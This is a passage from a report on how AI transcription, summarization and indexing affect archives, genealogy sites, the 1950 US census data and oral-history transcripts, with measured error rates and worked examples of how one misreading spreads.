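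Piryani and colleagues also tried having a model correct the text before answering. They recommend this, but their results are mixed. On 513 English questions, the share of responses identical to the expected answer rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, while the share that contained it fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. Correcting the answer afterwards, without the passage, was worse on both measures.

### An assistant for 239 years of Swiss newspapers

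In the Lausanne newspaper study, Konstantinidis and colleagues built a complete assistant of this kind. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which first finds relevant passages and then has a language model write an answer from them. They loaded 500,000 passages from nine periodicals published between 1762 and 2001. Apple's recognizer transcribed the passages, and Gemini 3 Flash corrected the text. For each passage, the system also stores an AI-written title, summary and keywords, along with lists of the people, places, organizations and events it mentions.

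For each question, the system runs a keyword search and a search by meaning. A second model, the reranker, compares the question with each of the 50 best passages and ranks them. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer from the top few. The researchers tested several versions of the system on 384 questions, using five passages per answer in the tests reported here.

| Version | Answer score |
|---|---|
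| Keyword search only | 52.2% |
| Keyword search and search by meaning | 60.2% |
| The same, with reranking | 64.7% |
| The same, with reranking and corrected OCR text | 67.4% |

Improving the search raised the score far more than correcting the text did. Without the reranker, correction even worsened the ranking of passages. Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that correcting the text in advance is less essential for broad questions, since the model can often answer despite OCR noise. That is plausible when the errors are garbled words, but not when they are wrong words that read naturally.

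The best score, 67.4%, is a weighted average of factual agreement with a reference answer (three quarters) and general similarity to it (one quarter). A wrong answer on the right topic can be very similar, so the score is not the percentage of answers that were right. If similarity averaged 90%, factual agreement would average about 60%. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged their facts, which is another reason for caution. The test also included only five questions that the newspapers couldn't answer, too few to estimate how often the system would invent a reply.

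*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of retrieval on 11 kinds of difficult documents, found that errors in structure and meaning can cause substantial retrieval failures even when the CER and WER are low.

### One misread year, from the page to the answer

Some misread numerals can be detected from context. In a Lausanne notice inviting bids to supply bread and meat to the cantonal hospices, the OCR program Tesseract read the French word "à" as 4 three times. The deadline for bids, noon on 22 June, became "22 Juin 4 midi". Gemini 3 Pro corrected all three errors, since "22 June 4 noon" makes no sense. If Tesseract had read 22 as 23, the mistake would have been undetectable from the sentence alone.

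On the invented register page, the clerk wrote the year once, at the top, and the 4 in "1742" has faded. The recognizer outputs "1712". Post-correction doesn't change it, because 1712 is a plausible year and no other date on the page contradicts it. The indexing program then copies 1712 into the entry for every burial on the page, and the summary begins "Burials for 1712".

Years later, someone asks an archive assistant when Mary Hewett of the Mill died. Her name is correct in the index, so the system finds the right passage. The answer reads "Mary Hewett, a widow of the Mill, was buried in 1712" and links to the page. It agrees with the transcription, the index and the summary, but all of them depend on the same reading of one digit. A family historian might rule Mary out as the mother of a child born in 1715.

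Another user asks which widows the parish buried in the 1740s. The assistant limits the search to those years and discards the page before the answering model sees it. The answer lists other widows but leaves out Mary. Because this user has no link to follow, they are less likely to notice the mistake than the user who received a wrong date.

The Swiss system can dismiss passages in a similar way. Its search uses the stored dates, places and names to rule out those that do not fit a question. (A newspaper's publication date is usually safe, because a library can take it from the catalogue, but the lists of people and places come from the text.)

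Checking the date against the rest of the book could catch the error. If the pages on either side are dated 1741 and 1743, then 1712 is almost certainly wrong. The Finnish church project used this kind of evidence to correct its years. A system that splits a register into separate passages loses this evidence.

### What a summary can change when the transcription is right

A summary can be flawed even when the transcription is perfect. These invented examples show six ways a summary can depart from its source without sounding wrong.

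| Distortion | In the record | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented detail | "Mary Hewett, widdow, of the Mill" | The miller's widow |
| Lost qualification | "supposed to be aged about 80" | Aged 80 |
| Omission | "pauper", in the margin | No mention of poverty |
| Merged people | Two burials, of a widow and an infant, both Mary Hewett | One Mary Hewett |
| Modern term | "died of a dropsy" | Died of heart failure |
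| Flattened point of view | "the constable reports her to be idle" | She was idle |

The clerk wrote only that the woman lived at the mill. Her husband could have been a carter or a servant there, but a careful reader might still accept the description "the miller's widow." The radiology experiment described earlier suggests that lost qualifications can accumulate when one program summarizes another's summary.

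Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on what the summary is for. Summarizing a register page as "burials for 1742" may be enough for a parish history, but it omits the "pauper" written in the margin, the one word that matters to a study of poor relief. Whoever writes the summary has to guess what readers will want to know, and an AI model given a single page and no instructions has little to base that guess on.

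The risk of mistaking two people for one grows when a system draws one answer from several documents. When asked about the Fête des Vignerons, a Swiss winegrowers' festival, the Lausanne assistant correctly combined several newspaper issues to list the years 1905, 1927 and 1955. The same procedure would be risky for a common name, because passages about two different Mary Hewetts look as closely related as passages about one.

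Replacing an old term with a modern one can add a claim that isn't in the record. Dropsy meant swelling from excess fluid, which can come from disease of the heart, kidneys or liver, so a summary that changes "dropsy" to "heart failure" adds a diagnosis that nobody made. A search for "dropsy" would also miss that summary. There are good reasons to replace some old language, particularly insulting terms for groups of people, and archivists have tested language models for this work. *‘Appears to be about’* (Wise, Fenlon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 user study in which people preferred descriptions written by a model, or by a model and a person together, to the older human ones. They found the new descriptions more specific and liked the added context. Keeping the original term beside the new one would update the language without losing the original meaning or making the record harder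 to find.

Losing the source's point of view is most serious in records that one side wrote about another. If a police file calls a student subversive and the summary says "a subversive student", the catalogue presents the accusation as fact. Summaries can also add a slant that wasn't in the source, as when Sanjurjo got tales of adversity and redemption from registers of Havana's prisoners.

### 140 catalogue entries by ChatGPT

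Wise and colleagues tested how well an ordinary chatbot describes a small archive's documents. They used ChatGPT-4o to describe 140 items, mostly scanned papers and photographs, from the history collection of 4-H, the largest youth organization in the United States. They wrote informal prompts to imitate volunteers without training in AI.

Each entry followed Dublin Core, a standard set of 15 fields such as title, creator, date and subject. Five people divided the entries among themselves and judged each for accuracy, completeness, consistency, objectivity, clarity and several other qualities. A second person reviewed 40 entries.

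ChatGPT filled in an average of 14 fields per entry, and about 70% of them were accurate, leaving about four wrong fields per entry. The 70% figure slightly overstates the quality of the entries, because fields that were true but nearly useless counted as accurate. For a set of minutes, ChatGPT gave the creator as "4-H Subcommittee" although the document named someone more specific. It described one 56-page document in two sentences.

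Some of the worst errors were in dates and relationships. ChatGPT often took a date from the file name, which could be the date of scanning, and entered it as the date of creation, even for items that were obviously old. In the field for related material, it invented plausible collections for items to belong to, such as "National 4-H Conference records and publications". It mistook "The Production Center at Arthur Young", a company named on a videotape case, for a man called Arthur Young who had created a brochure.

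In one case, ChatGPT wrote an entry from its own transcription. The transcription was entirely false, with invented headings, passages and contact details, but the entry described that transcription accurately. A reviewer who compared the entry only with the transcription would have approved it.

ChatGPT sometimes flagged its guesses with phrases like "appears to be about", which the study's title quotes, or "assumed based on IRS reference", but more often it did not. When it wrote "unknown", it was right to do so 81% of the time on average. But entries without any unknowns were no more accurate than those with several, so readers could not take the absence of a warning as a sign of accuracy.

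The reviewers also found most of the entries fairly complete and objective, partly because ChatGPT often reused the wording of the documents. In a police archive, such reuse would carry the police's wording into the catalogue. ChatGPT correctly expanded obscure abbreviations and identified a "Mr. Pressler" in the Congressional Record as Senator Larry Pressler. Wise and colleagues consider the entries substantial rough drafts that need a person to check every item.

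Newer models would probably do better on the videotape and the long document. Ability matters less for the invented collections, because the team supplied items one at a time and told ChatGPT nothing about the collection. No model could have known the right answer, so the useful improvement would be to leave the field empty.

Earlier tests of AI cataloguing reached conflicting results, perhaps partly because the models worked from different material. In one of the most favorable studies that Wise and colleagues review, ChatGPT produced accurate entries for six items from their titles alone. Five of those items already had catalogue entries elsewhere, which may have been in the model's training data. In another study, which used scans of 105 items, ChatGPT struggled with complex cases. Archives mostly hold papers that exist nowhere else, so the first study's success is unlikely to carry over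 to them.

### Whether summaries only help people find records

One defense of imperfect summaries is that their errors do little harm, because a summary only directs readers to the record, and anyone who cares about the facts will open it.

This is a good argument where the alternative is no description at all. Wise and colleagues cite estimates that 70 to 80% of institutional collections are unprocessed and cannot be found on the web. An entry with four wrong fields can still lead someone to a box that nobody would otherwise have requested. If a letter is wrongly described as being about a mill, the reader loses a few minutes checking it.

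Omissions in summaries are harder to catch than false mentions, because they give researchers no reason to open the record. Suppose 50 letters in a collection of 1,000 mention a strike. The summaries mention it for 40 of them, and also for 10 unrelated letters. A historian who searches the summaries opens those 50 letters, discards the 10 false leads and writes that 40 letters discuss the strike, missing the 10 whose summaries left it out.

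The defense also assumes that readers can open the record and understand it. Some records are available only in a distant reading room. Others are in a language or handwriting that the reader can't read, so that reader has to rely on the summary. Many of the people AI descriptions are supposed to help are in this position.

Software may use a record's description without ever opening the record. An archive assistant that filters by stored names and places treats those lists as facts about the documents, and a researcher who counts subjects across 100,000 catalogue entries does the same. When descriptions are used as evidence and not just to find records, they need to be as accurate as a source.

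The Lausanne system stores the position of each passage on the scanned page. Its interface shows the passages behind every answer and lets users go on to the archival material. Users who stop at the passage can miss a transcription error, because the passage is itself machine text. If they check the year of Mary's burial there, they will read 1712 again, because the faded 4 is visible only in the scan.

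## Family history records indexed by AI

Genealogy websites also build on index entries, but their software does so automatically. Members save the results in family trees that other members copy. The two largest sites discussed here are Ancestry, a company, and FamilySearch, a nonprofit sponsored by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. FamilySearch's users share one tree, which contains 1.8 billion people, 163 million of them added in 2025, according to the website LDS365.

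### From a page to a family tree

A genealogy index reduces a page to a few fields, such as name, date, place and relationship ("wife", "son"). A matching program then searches for other entries that might concern the same person. It can't require exact agreement, because clerks varied their spelling and people misstated their ages. *Links and legibility* (Ghosh, Hwang and Squires, 2022) compares eight programs that economists use to match people between US censuses. Some require identical names, while others accept similar spellings or convert names to a phonetic code. Some reject a match if anyone else with that name is within two years of the same age.

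Genealogy sites show users likely matches as hints. A user who accepts a hint adds its dates, places and relatives to a tree. The sites also draw hints from other people's trees, so the same index entry can reach a user twice, once directly and once through the tree of someone who has already accepted it.

FamilySearch's AI Research Assistant suggests relatives who are not yet in a user's tree. *What's New from FamilySearch at RootsTech 2026* (Genealogy's Star, 2026), a blogger's summary of a FamilySearch video, reports that the assistant runs more than a dozen checks for duplicates and inconsistent details, and helps users add about 10,000 names a day. At that rate it would supply 3.7 million names a year, or about 2% of the tree's growth in 2025. FamilySearch is also developing checks on whether a parent was of childbearing age or a family's move was plausible. These should catch impossible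 families, but they can miss errors that produce a plausible family.

### How one letter can merge two women

Suppose the software has indexed the 1742 burial of Mary Hewett, the widow at the mill, under "Mary Hewitt". A different woman named Mary Hewitt married in the next parish in 1708, and nobody has found her burial. Because the name matches exactly, the place is close and the date is plausible, the site offers the burial as a hint to one of Mary Hewitt's descendants, who accepts it.

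The descendant's tree now places Mary Hewitt at the mill. The program searches that parish, allows for spelling variations, and finds the 1715 baptism of Thomas, son of Mary Hewett of the Mill. The descendant adds Thomas to the tree. The burial and baptism records support each other because they concern the same woman, but she is a different person from the Mary Hewitt in the tree.

Twelve other people copy the tree. A thirteenth has doubts about the burial and checks the other trees, which all agree because they come from the same source.

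A misread age can have the same effect. If the software misreads 21 as 27 in a census, the right person may fall outside the age range the program accepts, and a younger person of the same name may fall inside it.

The thirteen trees that list the wrong burial amount to one piece of evidence, like manuscripts copied from the same original. *Reexamining Technological Support for Genealogy Research, Collaboration, and Education* (Shan and Luther, 2024) quotes an experienced genealogist: "Just because it's there 40 times doesn't mean it's true."

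Whether the mistake keeps spreading depends on what share of people check the page image before copying. Suppose an average of 1.5 people consider copying each wrong tree. If half of them check the image and reject the burial, each wrong tree produces 0.75 new ones, and the mistake dies out after an average of four trees, including the first. If only a quarter do, each wrong tree produces 1.125 new ones, and the mistake can spread indefinitely.

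*Is this correct?* (2022) proves a similar result for a general model of knowledge in which each new item builds on an earlier one. Errors disappear if people check often enough and trace each claim back far enough; otherwise they can persist forever. Comparing a family tree with the tree it came from is a shallow check because it goes back only one step.

No published study appears to have measured how fast errors spread through real online trees. The best evidence comes from Shan and Luther's interviews with ten experts and ten newcomers. Several newcomers admitted that when they started, they accepted hints without checking them. One believed after a weekend that he had traced his family to England in about 1200. Some people also keep untested guesses in public trees, where visitors may mistake them for conclusions. The interviews show that careless copying happens, but 20 people are too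 few to show how common it is.

Many family trees are the work of careful people, though. Ghosh and colleagues think the links that genealogists make between records are likely to be right, because descendants can use birth and marriage certificates that census-matching programs don't use. Economists test their matching programs against these links. That test will become less independent if more of the links begin as automated hints.

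### How accurate indexes are

Indexes made by people also contain many errors. Ancestry and FamilySearch indexed the 1940 US census separately, and FamilySearch used more than 150,000 volunteers, according to Legacy Family Tree's *1940 US Census Index is Now Complete* (2012). Ghosh and colleagues paired 93% of the 132 million entries across the two indexes and found that only 72% of the pairs had identical names, even ignoring capitals, spaces and special characters.

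When two transcriptions differ, at least one is wrong, unless they follow different rules on matters such as abbreviations. The two error rates must therefore add up to at least 28%, or average at least 14%. This fits fairly well with a small informal test by the genealogist Randy Seaver, who found error rates of 12% for FamilySearch and 23% for Ancestry (*1940 U.S. Census Comparisons*, 2012). If those errors were independent, the indexes would agree on about 68% of names.

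To isolate the effect of handwriting, Ghosh and colleagues looked at streets where a different census taker had covered each side, so that similar neighbors were recorded in different handwriting. The indexes agreed on 53% of names in poor handwriting and 88% in clear handwriting. The researchers estimate that going from poor to clear handwriting raised the share of people a program could match to the 1930 census by 16 to 41%.

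The share of matches in which the parents' birthplaces conflicted also fell, by 12 to 23%. This is weaker evidence that false matches declined, because 82% of matches with such conflicts in an earlier sample were correct.

AI's accuracy at reading names in handwritten records varies widely across published tests. On death certificates from Curaçao, the system in *REE-HDSC* (2024) got about 33% of the names of the dead right at first and 60% after retraining. Some apparent errors were differences between the certificates and the reference list. Automatic correction brought no overall gain. A quality check was more useful, since 85% of the names that passed it were right. These made up 63% of all names, which means that only about 17% of the rest were right.

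*DARE* (2022) reports a better result on the 1916 Danish census, where the software read an estimated 87% of last names correctly. This estimate assumes that the software did as well on entries that people couldn't read as on those they could. Marks meaning "same as above" often caused trouble, as they did in the Finnish parish records.

Printed lists are easier to transcribe. In *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) compared machine and manual transcriptions of a US directory of physicians. A script using commercial OCR and rules written by AI coding agents recovered about 97% of the manual records. Combining its output with that of a multimodal language model raised this to about 98%. The researchers don't know how many errors the manual version contains, so these percentages measure agreement with it rather than accuracy.

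None of these tests compares people and software on the same handwritten pages, and none covers MyHeritage, another large genealogy company.

### Two AI indexes of the 1950 census

The US National Archives released the 1950 census on April 1, 2022, with a name index that the public could search. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, reports that its Textract software extracted about 130 million handwritten names. The index was partial because it gave surnames mainly for heads of household and for people whose surname differed from the head's, according to Twelve Key's *1950 Census* (2022).

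Macchi's National Archives article *1950 Census Release Will Offer Enhanced Digital Access, Public Collaboration Opportunity* (2021) quotes a project manager who, before the release, described the software as "about as good as the human eye". The Archives does not appear to have published an error rate to support this. In *Volunteers Can Contribute to Nation's History by Collaborating on 1950 Census Records* (2022), it called the index a first draft, which seems fairer. RocHistory's *1950 Census* reports finding a sister, Diane, indexed as "Ulane" and a brother, David, as "Lavid" on the first day.

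Ancestry built its own index with its own handwriting software. According to a company presentation, *Handwriting Recognition Technology* (Akenhead, 2023), the 1940 index took six months for 132 million names, and the 1950 index took nine days for 151 million. The presentation's results slide compares speed but not accuracy. Ancestry's next projects were the 1931 Canadian census and French censuses from 1836 to 1911.

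FamilySearch recruited thousands of volunteers to check the names and household groupings in Ancestry's AI index of the 1950 census against the census pages. Ancestry's site already offered the unreviewed version, according to the blog Climbing My Family Tree (2022). New York Family History's *1950 Census Indexing* describes one entry that needed a human reviewer, in which the surname Blacksnake was indexed as "Blackmalo".

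IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that prepares census records for research, has done the closest thing to an outside audit of Ancestry's 1950 data. It found these problems in its first release, which covered 152 million people.

| Item | Problem in the data |
|---|---|
| Entries that are not separate people | Just under 1 million, about 0.65% of the file |
| Infants under one | 54% of the expected number |
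| Total income and wages | Exactly right only 70–75% of the time |
| People who finished high school or attended college | About 15% too few |
| Japanese and Chinese people in California | About half the published number |

IPUMS does not give an error rate for names or separate software errors from human ones, but its results show that errors can affect some groups much more than others. Less than 1% of entries were spurious, yet a study of infants or of Chinese Californians would have been badly wrong. Infants were undercounted because the transcription often misinterpreted a month of birth. IPUMS edited the ages of people it suspected were children, which raised the number of infants to 88% of the published count.

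Some indexed entries describe people who never existed. A census taker wrote a note beginning "not at home see sheet", and Ancestry's index recorded it as a man named George Scheel. Zhao, in *Enhancing the Precision of Vast Historical Datasets via Deep Learning and AI*, estimates that the 1950 census data contain one to two million excess entries. Zhao built a detector that, in a test, caught 91% of the false entries and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the valid ones.

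Those rates would be a problem across the whole census. About one in nine test entries was false because Zhao favored pages with many crossed-out lines, but in the census the share is closer to one in a hundred. At the test rates, the detector would flag roughly 6.5 million real people while catching one or two million false entries. It might do better on cleaner pages, but deleting everything it flagged would be reckless.

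Older indexes also contain people who never existed. One sheet from the 1910 census carried a note to omit every line marked "O" because those residents had been fraudulently invented, but the data digitized decades later included them as people. Nelson, Magnuson and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *Historical Context and Creation of the IPUMS Ancestry Full Count U.S. Population* and count at least six steps between a household's original answers and the data researchers now use.

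### Pension files and full-text search

In November 2024, the National Archives announced that AI-generated text was available for all 2,322,137 pages of its Revolutionary War pension and bounty-land files. FamilySearch had trained the model on 30,000 pages transcribed by volunteers, about 1.3% of the total, according to the announcement reposted in *National Archives Goes AI* (2024).

The announcement gives no accuracy figure, and no independent measurement appears to exist. Leading systems of 2024 got 7 to 11% of characters wrong on papers of a similar age in the English handwriting tests described earlier. FamilySearch's model trained on these very files, so it may have done better.

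FamilySearch also transcribes its own collections. According to Genealogy's Star, its full-text search grew from 100 million images in 2024, when it was introduced, to 1.2 billion in 2025. Campaspe Genealogy's *FamilySearch* (2026) gives a count of 2.4 billion "results" for January 16, 2026, but a result is not necessarily an image, so this figure can't be compared with the earlier ones to measure growth.

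According to a FamilySearch (2026) conference description, the software uses generative AI to transcribe each page, then identifies names, dates and places. Search results also include AI-written summaries with names and relationships, which the site can translate automatically. The first version of a record that a user sees may therefore be a translated summary of an AI transcription.

FamilySearch warns of transcription errors in its *Full-Text Search* and advises users to look at the original image. It also suggests searching for "C?le" to find people named Cole, because a handwritten *o* can look like an *a* or an *e*. Neither FamilySearch nor any independent source appears to have published an overall error rate for the service.

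### Whether corrections reach the copies

On the National Archives' 1950 census site, anyone with an email address can submit a better transcription of a name. Twelve Key's *1950 Census Website Improvement* (2022) reports that the site has displayed these submissions beside the machine's version since May 17, 2022. According to Climbing My Family Tree, the Archives accepts corrections of the census taker's mistakes as well as the software's. The census itself is left unchanged.

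These corrections improve searches on the Archives' site. Ancestry has a separate index, so someone who corrects "Ulane" on one site can't assume that the other will change. FamilySearch now also lets users edit its AI transcripts.

Corrections don't always replace the error, even on the site where people submit them. Human indexers recorded a man named Christopher as "Elizabether Orr" on Ancestry. Users repeatedly annotated the entry with his real name, but the site still displayed the wrong one, according to *Ancestry's indexing experiment with firms in China*.

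Errors that affect whole batches of records are harder to fix. A user in FamilySearch's *indexing errors* discussions reported more than 120,000 records wrongly attributed to Barbados. *Correcting errors is more time consuming* (Brown, 2024) describes whole pages of the 1950 census on which "Ky", for Kentucky, was indexed as New York. When Brown helped to review the index before its completion, each page went quickly. Fixing the same kinds of errors afterwards took much longer, especially when a household continued onto a second page.

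Reviewers can work faster if they are shown many images that the software transcribed identically and asked to pick out the odd ones. *CENSUS-HWR* (2023) calls this reverse indexing. Reviewers should easily spot "Blacksnake" among other names, but they could still miss "Hewett" on a screen full of Hewitts.

Corrections can reach later users if the data have versions. In January 2025, for example, IPUMS corrected more than 1.3 million records because it had mistakenly coded most people born in Washington State as born in Washington, D.C. It warned that citizenship and other variables derived from birthplace might also be wrong, and told researchers to download the data again. It also provides identifiers for comparing versions.

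A user who accepts a hint normally copies its details into their family tree, so a later change to the index doesn't change the copy. No published study appears to have tracked whether corrections to an index reach the trees that relied on it. In Mary's case, correcting her surname in the index would help the next person who searched for Hewett, but thirteen trees could still give the wrong burial.

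### What genealogists' standards require

Professional genealogists had rules for this problem before AI. The Genealogical Proof Standard, as Shan and Luther summarize it, requires reasonably exhaustive research, complete and accurate citations, thorough analysis, resolution of conflicting evidence, and a soundly written conclusion. Genealogists also distinguish original sources from derivative ones, and an index entry is derivative however accurate it is. The experts in the interviews treated hints and other people's trees as clues to verify for themselves.

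The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy, a group of genealogists, added five principles for AI: accuracy, disclosure, privacy, education, and compliance with law and contracts. In May 2025, the National Genealogical Society adopted them in full in *Guiding Principles for Responsible AI in Genealogy* (2025). The coalition's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026) also list the Board for Certification of Genealogists and several other professional bodies as supporters, but not Ancestry, FamilySearch or MyHeritage.

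Under the accuracy principle, genealogists should verify information "with other records". That is sound, but it leaves out the simplest check, opening the image of the same record. In the example, Thomas's baptism record seemed to confirm the wrong burial, but the image of the burial record would have shown the spelling.

Ordinary users also have difficulty disclosing AI use. The principle applies when AI "materially influences" content, but a person who accepts a hint may not know that software transcribed the page, matched the names or did both.

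In November 2025, the coalition issued a statement on images altered by AI, including images of records. The coalition asks people to label these images, cite the original, and never use the altered version to prove identity, time or place. A tool that sharpens a damaged surname on a faded page may also invent part of it.

### What becomes findable

The alternative to a flawed index is often no index. Campaspe Genealogy counted another 5.9 billion FamilySearch images that were browsable but untranscribed, and only some of those had an index. People are unlikely to transcribe them all. In the directory study, Dahl and colleagues paid €14.70 a page for manual transcription and about €0.03 for machine processing. At those prices, transcribing the pension files would cost about €34 million by hand and €70,000 by machine, although handwriting would change both figures.

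Full-text search can also find people whom a conventional index would omit. An index of pension files would normally list the soldier, but the files contain testimony from many others. In one, the 83-year-old widow of Gershom Martin described how, 60 years earlier, British soldiers had plundered her home and driven away the cattle while he was on militia duty. *Volunteer Archivists Decipher Thousands of Untold Stories from the American Revolution* cites her story as an example of what the transcription project has uncovered.

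Transcriptions, like summaries, can be less accurate when they are used to find records than when they are used as evidence. If software correctly transcribes 60% of the names in an unindexed collection, a name search can find 60 of every 100 people in it. The same accuracy would be far too low for automated hints, because a user can add a wrong hint to a family tree without seeing the original page.

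## Oral histories and other recordings transcribed by AI

A family historian can check an index entry against the page image in a few seconds. Checking a passage in the transcript of a tape takes at least as long as the passage lasts, and making sure nothing is missing requires playing the whole recording. Transcribing by hand takes even longer, roughly four hours for each hour of audio according to the University of New Mexico's *Planning and running an oral history project*. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (Wong, Wong She and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of linguists in which the figure was as high as 40 hours.

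A recording lacks some information that a page would give. "Hewett" and "Hewitt" sound the same, so a listener cannot tell from the sound which spelling a narrator's family used. A recording also captures pauses and laughter, which written words lack. The New Mexico guide advises interviewers to allow silences because "they're often where the most honest moments live". Suppose an interviewer asks a retired miner whether the company knew that the roof was unsafe. The miner says nothing for six seconds, laughs, and answers, "No, they never knew." A transcript of the words alone would record a denial and omit the silence and laugh that might cast doubt on it.

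Old recordings are harder to transcribe because they were made on a variety of recorders, the tapes pick up noise as they age, and the speakers use a range of dialects and languages (Library of Congress, 2020). When two people talk at once, software may also assign one person's words to the other. If the interviewer's "so you were frightened" ends up in the narrator's turn, the interviewer's suggestion appears as the narrator's testimony.

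### How silence turns into sentences

Many archives use Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022. It can fill a pause with likely words, much as a vision-language model can fill a blank page. These invented words can also cause later errors, because Whisper can use its transcript of one stretch of audio as context for the next. Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) note in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* that Whisper drops this context when its output looks unreliable, since errors would otherwise carry forward.

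*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside test of the problem, run in spring 2023. The researchers ran 13,140 short segments, nearly 40 hours of audio, through Whisper twice, looked for long passages that differed between runs, and checked them by hand. The segments came from research interviews in which people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a control group retold Cinderella, described pictures and talked about their lives.

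They found invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true number was probably higher, because an invention that came out the same both times escaped the search. The share sounds small, but the segments averaged only ten seconds, so each run produced about four invented passages per hour of audio. (Whole interviews might give a different rate, since the researchers submitted the segments one at a time.)

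Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the texts Whisper invented to be harmful. Of all the invented texts, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained false names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained phrases borrowed from broadcasters or websites. When one speaker mentioned three men who provided care, Whisper gave two people names and jobs and added an uncle. Its transcript of part of the Cinderella story ended with "Thank you for watching!"

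That phrase suggests that Whisper was trained on video subtitles. The study also cites reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe YouTube videos for training GPT-4, but this is weak support because it shows how OpenAI used Whisper's output, not what Whisper was trained on.

Whisper was more likely to invent text when recordings had more pauses. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for the control group, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the aphasia group's segments and 1.2% of the control group's. However, the link is too weak for an archive to use pauses to decide which passages to check. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with invented text were 42.4% non-vocal, and those without were 40.6%.

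By December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments, an improvement on the spring, when it had done so in 125 of them on both runs. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions from five other companies' services and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they compared the services only on segments where Whisper had failed, which is weak evidence about where the others might fail. A follow-up by Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, used a larger set of recordings and transcripts from October 2023. It again found inventions only in Whisper's output, and 53 of the 56 were in segments from people with aphasia.

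The problem is no longer specific to one company. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that the newer models Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of noise recordings that should have produced none, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. Whisper's large-v3 model wrote text for 40.3% of the non-speech clips in a test cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), and for 86.9% in a test in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, by Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026). The rates probably differ this much because the tests used different clips. They don't predict how much of an interview transcript will be wrong, but they suggest a risk of invented text on tapes with music, applause or a long blank stretch at the end.

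Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) offers a simpler remedy, which is to search transcripts for the most common invented phrases and remove them. A broadcasting archive would have to do this carefully, because some presenters did thank people for watching, and the search could remove those words too.

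### What a clean transcript leaves out

Speech software also removes words that people did say. If a narrator says, "We was, um, we was all frit going down there," the software might write, "We were all frightened going down there," which keeps the facts but loses the hesitation and the dialect.

In the tests by Mei and colleagues, most of the six services dropped "um" and similar sounds by default, while Amazon's kept them. Whisper sometimes dropped repeated words as well. These differences affect which service appears most accurate. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper was more accurate than Amazon when the researchers compared lightly cleaned transcripts, but less accurate when they removed hesitations and repetitions from both the transcripts and the ground truth.

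Tidying a transcript can serve the speaker. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia which version of a halting sentence they preferred, and all six chose the cleanest because they said it best reflected what they meant. A historian might still need the halting version to judge how sure a witness was. A University of Illinois library post argues that a person should decide whether to keep false starts, especially where the interviewer had power over the interviewee. With default settings, the software company makes that decision, and the reader may never learn that a decision was made.

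Evidence on regional grammar is more limited. When the archaeologist Goskar (2024) transcribed a Cornish recording, the transcript kept "We was waiting" but changed "towser", a dialect word for an apron, to "toaster".

A tidied transcript can score higher for accuracy than a verbatim one. Doug Boyd, who directs the University of Kentucky's oral history center, describes a free scoring program he made in Digital Omnium's *A New Tool to Measure Machine-Generated Transcript Accuracy*. The program ignores "um" by default and can also ignore notes such as "(laughs)". The center's house style changes "gonna" to "going to", so transcription software loses points for writing "gonna" even when the speaker said it.

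### Old tapes, accents and mixed languages

The best systems of 2005 got 20 to 30% of words wrong, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The best current ones get about 2% wrong when people read aloud and 5 to 12% when they speak freely. Gref, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) estimated a human error rate of 8.7% on German oral histories with clean sound. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports that machine transcripts of US religious radio came close to the level of agreement between human transcribers. Clear, planned speech gave better results than overlapping or telephone speech.

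Home-recorded cassettes are much harder to transcribe. Cochran and colleagues tested two commercial models, gpt-4o-transcribe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 19 cassette sides containing 10.6 hours of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, in the 1970s and 1980s. Nore, an experienced volunteer transcriber, had already corrected earlier machine drafts of the interviews, which differed from the corrected versions by 15 to 50%. The two models' error rates typically differed by 17.8 percentage points. On 5 sides, the weaker model (apparently Gemini, whose results were very unstable) made more errors than there were words on the tape, in some cases because it repeated text.

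The study's main question was whether background information helps. For each tape, Nore had supplied names, a short biography and a list of 34 local places, people and railroad terms. Giving all this to gpt-4o-transcribe did not detectably change its word error rate. Goskar, by contrast, corrected "toaster" by putting "towser" in the prompt.

The two results are compatible. The Skagway lists slightly improved transcription of the phrases on them, but those phrases were too small a share of the interviews to change the overall rate. Since people search for names, an archive may still find a list worth supplying. The Skagway scores also have a weakness because their ground truth was built on machine text, so any mistake that Nore overlooked in a draft became part of it.

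Wong and colleagues tested Whisper on interviews with elders in New Zealand's Cantonese-speaking community. The speaker in their sample switched between English, Cantonese, the related Taishanese, and Māori. The best of 16 setups got 12.1% of words wrong in nine and a half minutes of audio, even though it had automatically identified the language as Māori. The same model got 30% wrong when the researchers set the language to English.

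The errors affected the words that mattered most. In one passage, the speaker's point was the contrast between the words each parent used at home. An older version of Whisper turned the father's Taishanese phrase for "to eat", roughly *hiak fan*, into "Help Fan", and a Taishanese "thank you" into "or Dear". A reader of the English text would learn that the parents spoke differently but not how. In another passage, two versions rendered a phrase meaning "go to hell" as "New Zealand".

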